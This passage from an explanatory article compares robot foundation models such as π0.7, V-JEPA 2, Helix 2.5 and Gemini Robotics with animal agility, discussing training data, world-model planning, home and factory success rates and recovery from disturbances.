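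A large policy of this kind is called a robot foundation model. It learns from many tasks, and often from many robots, and engineers can then adapt it to new ones. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the company Physical Intelligence. The engineers started with a network of four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) already trained on pictures and text, so it could recognise a mug or a drawer before it had controlled any robot. They added a smaller network, with 860 million parameters, to produce movements.

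The training data include demonstrations by people guiding many different robots, videos that people filmed from their own point of view, and material from the web. At each moment the policy receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction. For the robot recordings, training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is the next stretch of recorded movement, o is what the robot has recently sensed and C is the instruction, together with some other information. π(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy gives to that movement.

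People do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages their movements will hit the cup. The movement network avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them, in five steps, into one plausible movement.

Some demonstrations are also clumsy, so C includes each recording's length, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the engineers always ask for a quality of five and no mistakes, so the policy can learn from bad attempts without copying them. In tests on folding laundry, adding worse recordings could harm a policy trained without these labels, while the policy trained with them kept improving.

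The robots' own practice comes last. In 2025 Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve an earlier model, π*0.6, on real-world tasks. π0.7 then learned from recordings of that practice, and it roughly matched specialised versions of π*0.6 at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It did worse at all three tasks when the engineers left out recordings of robots working on their own. Karpathy favours a similar approach, in which a network starts with broad human data and then improves by trial and error.

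The policy needs little information about the robot's body. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that it always outputs about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has used. Simpler robots don't use the extra numbers. The policy uses the camera images to identify which robot it is controlling.

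### Planning with a learned world model

A robot can also choose its movements by predicting their results, as LeCun recommends. *V-JEPA 2*, a 2025 system that uses LeCun's JEPA method, learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It then learned from fewer than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves.

The robot receives a picture of the goal. It tries out possible actions in the world model and looks for the ones with the smallest

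E(a) = | P(z, a) − z_goal |

Here z is the model's compressed description of the current camera image, P(z, a) is the predicted description after the actions a, and z_goal is the description of the goal image. The robot then moves, takes a new image and plans again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on two robot arms in different laboratories, without training for the particular tasks. Average success ranged from 25% to 100% across seven tests. Octo, a policy that doesn't plan in this way, matched the 100% in the easiest test but did worse in the other six. The laboratories' rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts each, so small differences mean little. The two systems also learned from different data, so planning may not explain the whole gap. The robot had help with the longer tasks. To pick up an object and put it down somewhere, it worked through three goals in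 turn, switching after a fixed number of steps.

π0.7 combines imitation with some prediction. A second network draws a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy works out which movements lead there. This makes the policy's job an inverse dynamics problem, like the simulated rat's. The pictures helped the robot to follow oddly worded instructions and to fold shirts with unfamiliar arms. They were essential when it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training recordings only showed food going the other way. In short new tasks, such as wiping headphones, they made little difference.

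These results support LeCun's view that prediction helps robots in new situations, but they don't support his specific method. The network generates complete pictures, including details that JEPA would leave out. It also generates only a desired result and doesn't compare what would happen after different actions. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) is closer to LeCun's method because it builds a robot policy on V-JEPA's compressed descriptions.

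### Unfamiliar kitchens, homes and factories

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions, such as to put things away or clean up a spill. It followed most of the instructions, counted separately. A robot that follows 90% of its instructions would complete a six-instruction sequence only 53% of the time if its failures were independent.

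Across all of Ai and colleagues' experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. They admit that "new" is hard to define, because a dataset this large may contain something similar to almost any task.

Their most informative test involved folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. π0.7 had learned to fold laundry only with smaller, lighter arms. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, also had plenty of practice with the smaller arms but had never folded a shirt with the heavy ones. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of their first attempts and π0.7 in 80%. π0.7 also adapted its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas the people in its training recordings had tilted the gripper.

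The human operators and the policy controlled the same robot body, which is rarely possible when comparing a robot with an animal. But the operators had to use two-fingered grippers, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds shirts as well as a person using their own hands.

Longer new tasks still needed human help. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction. A person had to talk it through steps such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The engineers then trained another network on these spoken instructions, and that network guided the robot about as well as the person had.

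In September 2026, the company Figure ran the largest test in unfamiliar homes. Its humanoid robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes near San Francisco. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not first learned from Figure's collection of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

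According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. These strict rules make 56% look worse than it otherwise might. A robot that put away each toy 96% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys in only 56% of trials, if its failures were independent. However, only the homes and objects were new to the robots, which had already learned these three chores from recordings made elsewhere.

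The comparison with the 9% model is good evidence that training on broad human data helps, because Figure used the same design, chore recordings and tests for both models. Helix 2.5 also started from random connections instead of a network trained on pictures and text, so its skill comes mainly from recordings of people acting in the physical world. This fits the reply on Brooks's behalf that machines get their abilities from the people they imitate.

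The amount of recorded data is growing quickly. Figure says it collects 35 minutes of human activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, which is nearly three times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, at twelve hours a day. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a policy trained on much less, about 20,000 hours of robot recordings. Its makers trained it further on 130 recordings per task, then tested it on 100 tasks with each of four kinds of robot. By comparison, the squirrels on the steel beam needed only five leaps to adjust a skill they already had.

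Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In factories, the robots can specialise. The success rate on a Mercedes-Benz production line was 96%, which would mean more than two failures an hour at one part a minute.

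Physical Intelligence also expects its customers to do some training for each job. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets them upload recordings and adapt a model to their own robots. The company says its models greatly reduce the data needed, but a robot that needs new recordings for each job is less adaptable than one that can start work in an unfamiliar house without them.

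All the success rates from these homes, kitchens and factories come from the companies that built the models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists ways to compare such models more independently, such as RoboArena, which tests general robot policies at many real-world sites.

### When something slips or moves

Animals are especially good at responding when something suddenly goes wrong, as when a branch dips or a foot slips. Testing robots in unfamiliar rooms measures a different ability, coping with new things. None of the success rates above measures how well robots do when somebody pushes them or moves an object as they reach for it.

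Robots can recover from some of their own mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which Helix 2.5 missed the last object it was tidying away, changed its angle and tried again. Ai and colleagues think training on imperfect attempts makes π0.7 more robust, presumably because the training data then includes more of the situations that follow a mistake.

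But these recoveries are slow. Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels, so it had time for a second try. A fast disturbance is harder for π0.7 because of how it plans. On most of its robots, it plans one second of movement at a time and carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of it before switching to a new plan. The engineers also trained it to tolerate up to 0.24 seconds of computing delay, which is about as long as a fox squirrel's whole landing.

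Between plans, a simple feedback controller pulls each joint towards its planned position, much like the controller in the model of a tripping mammal's leg. It can resist a small push but can't redirect the robot to grab something else.

A faster low-level policy could help. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level controller for the robot's body trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied physical properties. ANYmal learned to walk over rough ground through similar training, which also included pushes. Engineers can therefore get a good deal of robustness without an animal model if the simulator reproduces the disturbances a robot will meet. A shove to the body is probably easier to simulate than a wet plate sliding out of a gripper.

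Researchers have begun to test robots for this more directly, using new benchmarks. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests recovery when a movement goes off course, and *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests robustness at different stages of long household tasks. To compare robots with animals, researchers would need to disturb both in the same way. For example, they could shift a piece of food while a monkey or a robot was reaching for it, and measure how much each success rate fell.

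### Is skill or judgement the harder part?

Levine says that when Physical Intelligence began two years earlier, its biggest problem was getting basic motor skills to work reliably. He thinks those skills are now very good for many tasks, and that the harder part is making sensible decisions during a long job. He gives the example of a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. The robot could pick up the plate but didn't recognise that the plate needed washing again.

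π0.7's experience with the air fryer supports this diagnosis. The robot could perform the movements when a person told it each step, but couldn't choose the steps itself. Levine is fairly optimistic about this kind of problem because it resembles problems that language models face, so roboticists can borrow methods from other parts of AI.

If Levine is right, household robots mainly lack knowledge that people share and animals mostly don't have, so animals would be little help in supplying it. A rat, for example, is very good at handling food but has no reason to care whether a plate has touched the floor.

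His diagnosis fits slow work with a gripper better than agile movement. Salto still catches a pipe far more often than it balances on one, and better judgement wouldn't change that. The diagnosis may not cover all household work either. Helix 2.5 had learned how to do its three chores, so many of its failures probably came from seeing or handling objects badly, not from choosing the wrong steps.

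Deepak Pathak, a co-author of *LocoFormer* and the chief executive of Skild AI, gives the body a larger role. In TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*, he says, "Physicality, action, is the base framework for building intelligence." He wants AI to learn to sense and move before it learns language, as animals did. His robots practise in simulation, then keep adapting in the physical world.

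In *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports on a discussion between Pathak and an investor, and describes sensorimotor common sense as the root of human general intelligence. On this account, a backflip is easier for a robot than opening a door or climbing stairs because the robot mainly has to control its own body in free space, while on stairs it has to keep correcting its movements by sight. The same difference helps explain why drones can win races but still struggle in a thicket.

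Pathak's explanation of backflips and doors is convincing, but his claim about general intelligence is much less so. π0.7 reverses his order by learning from words and pictures before it learns to move. AI's success in mathematics also counts against his claim, as it does against Brooks's. The narrower claim that physical experience is the best way to acquire physical common sense may still be true.

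Levine and Pathak both have companies to promote. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Levine's company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors. Pathak's company, Skild, has raised $300 million from SoftBank, Jeff Bezos and others. Levine's diagnosis implies that his company has got past much of the hardest work on movement, and Pathak's implies that his company is building the foundation of general intelligence. The experiments with π0.7 are therefore better evidence than either man's opinion, though they too come from Levine's company.

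### Can robots do what a cat can do?

General-purpose models that grew out of language systems can now control robots, so LeCun's description of language systems as "completely helpless" in the physical world no longer fits them. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon used the four-legged robot Spot to put drink cans in a pedal bin. It first built a simulated copy of the bin and practised balancing on three legs while the fourth pressed the pedal. In another demonstration, it used a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside.

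These were demonstrations with no reported success rates, and the model had a lot of help. For the mug, it used ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place", so other software handled the details of the movement. It was also trained on pictures, not just text. Even so, practising in a simulator before acting is close to what LeCun recommends.

LeCun's comparison with a cat has held up better. A cat can't make a bed, so tasks with beds and towels are a poor measure of whether robots have caught up with it. Cats can jump onto a crowded shelf, steady themselves if it wobbles and chase a mouse that keeps changing direction. No robot in these tests did anything similar. A rat exploring an unfamiliar house also finds its own food and learns from what happens, while engineers chose every task for these robots and supplied recordings of how to do most of them.

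His explanation for the gap, that robots can't predict well enough, is only partly right. Figure's robots improved greatly by learning from human behaviour, with no change to the design of the network, so imitation was evidently far from its limits. Prediction did help π0.7 with some unfamiliar tasks. Engineers could test how much prediction matters for agility by training two identical robots on the same data, letting only one plan with a world model, and having both try to catch a moving object.

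More recordings of people may not be enough to give a robot a cat's agility, because people aren't that agile themselves. Engineers would have to get such skills from simulation, the robot's own practice, or recordings of cats.
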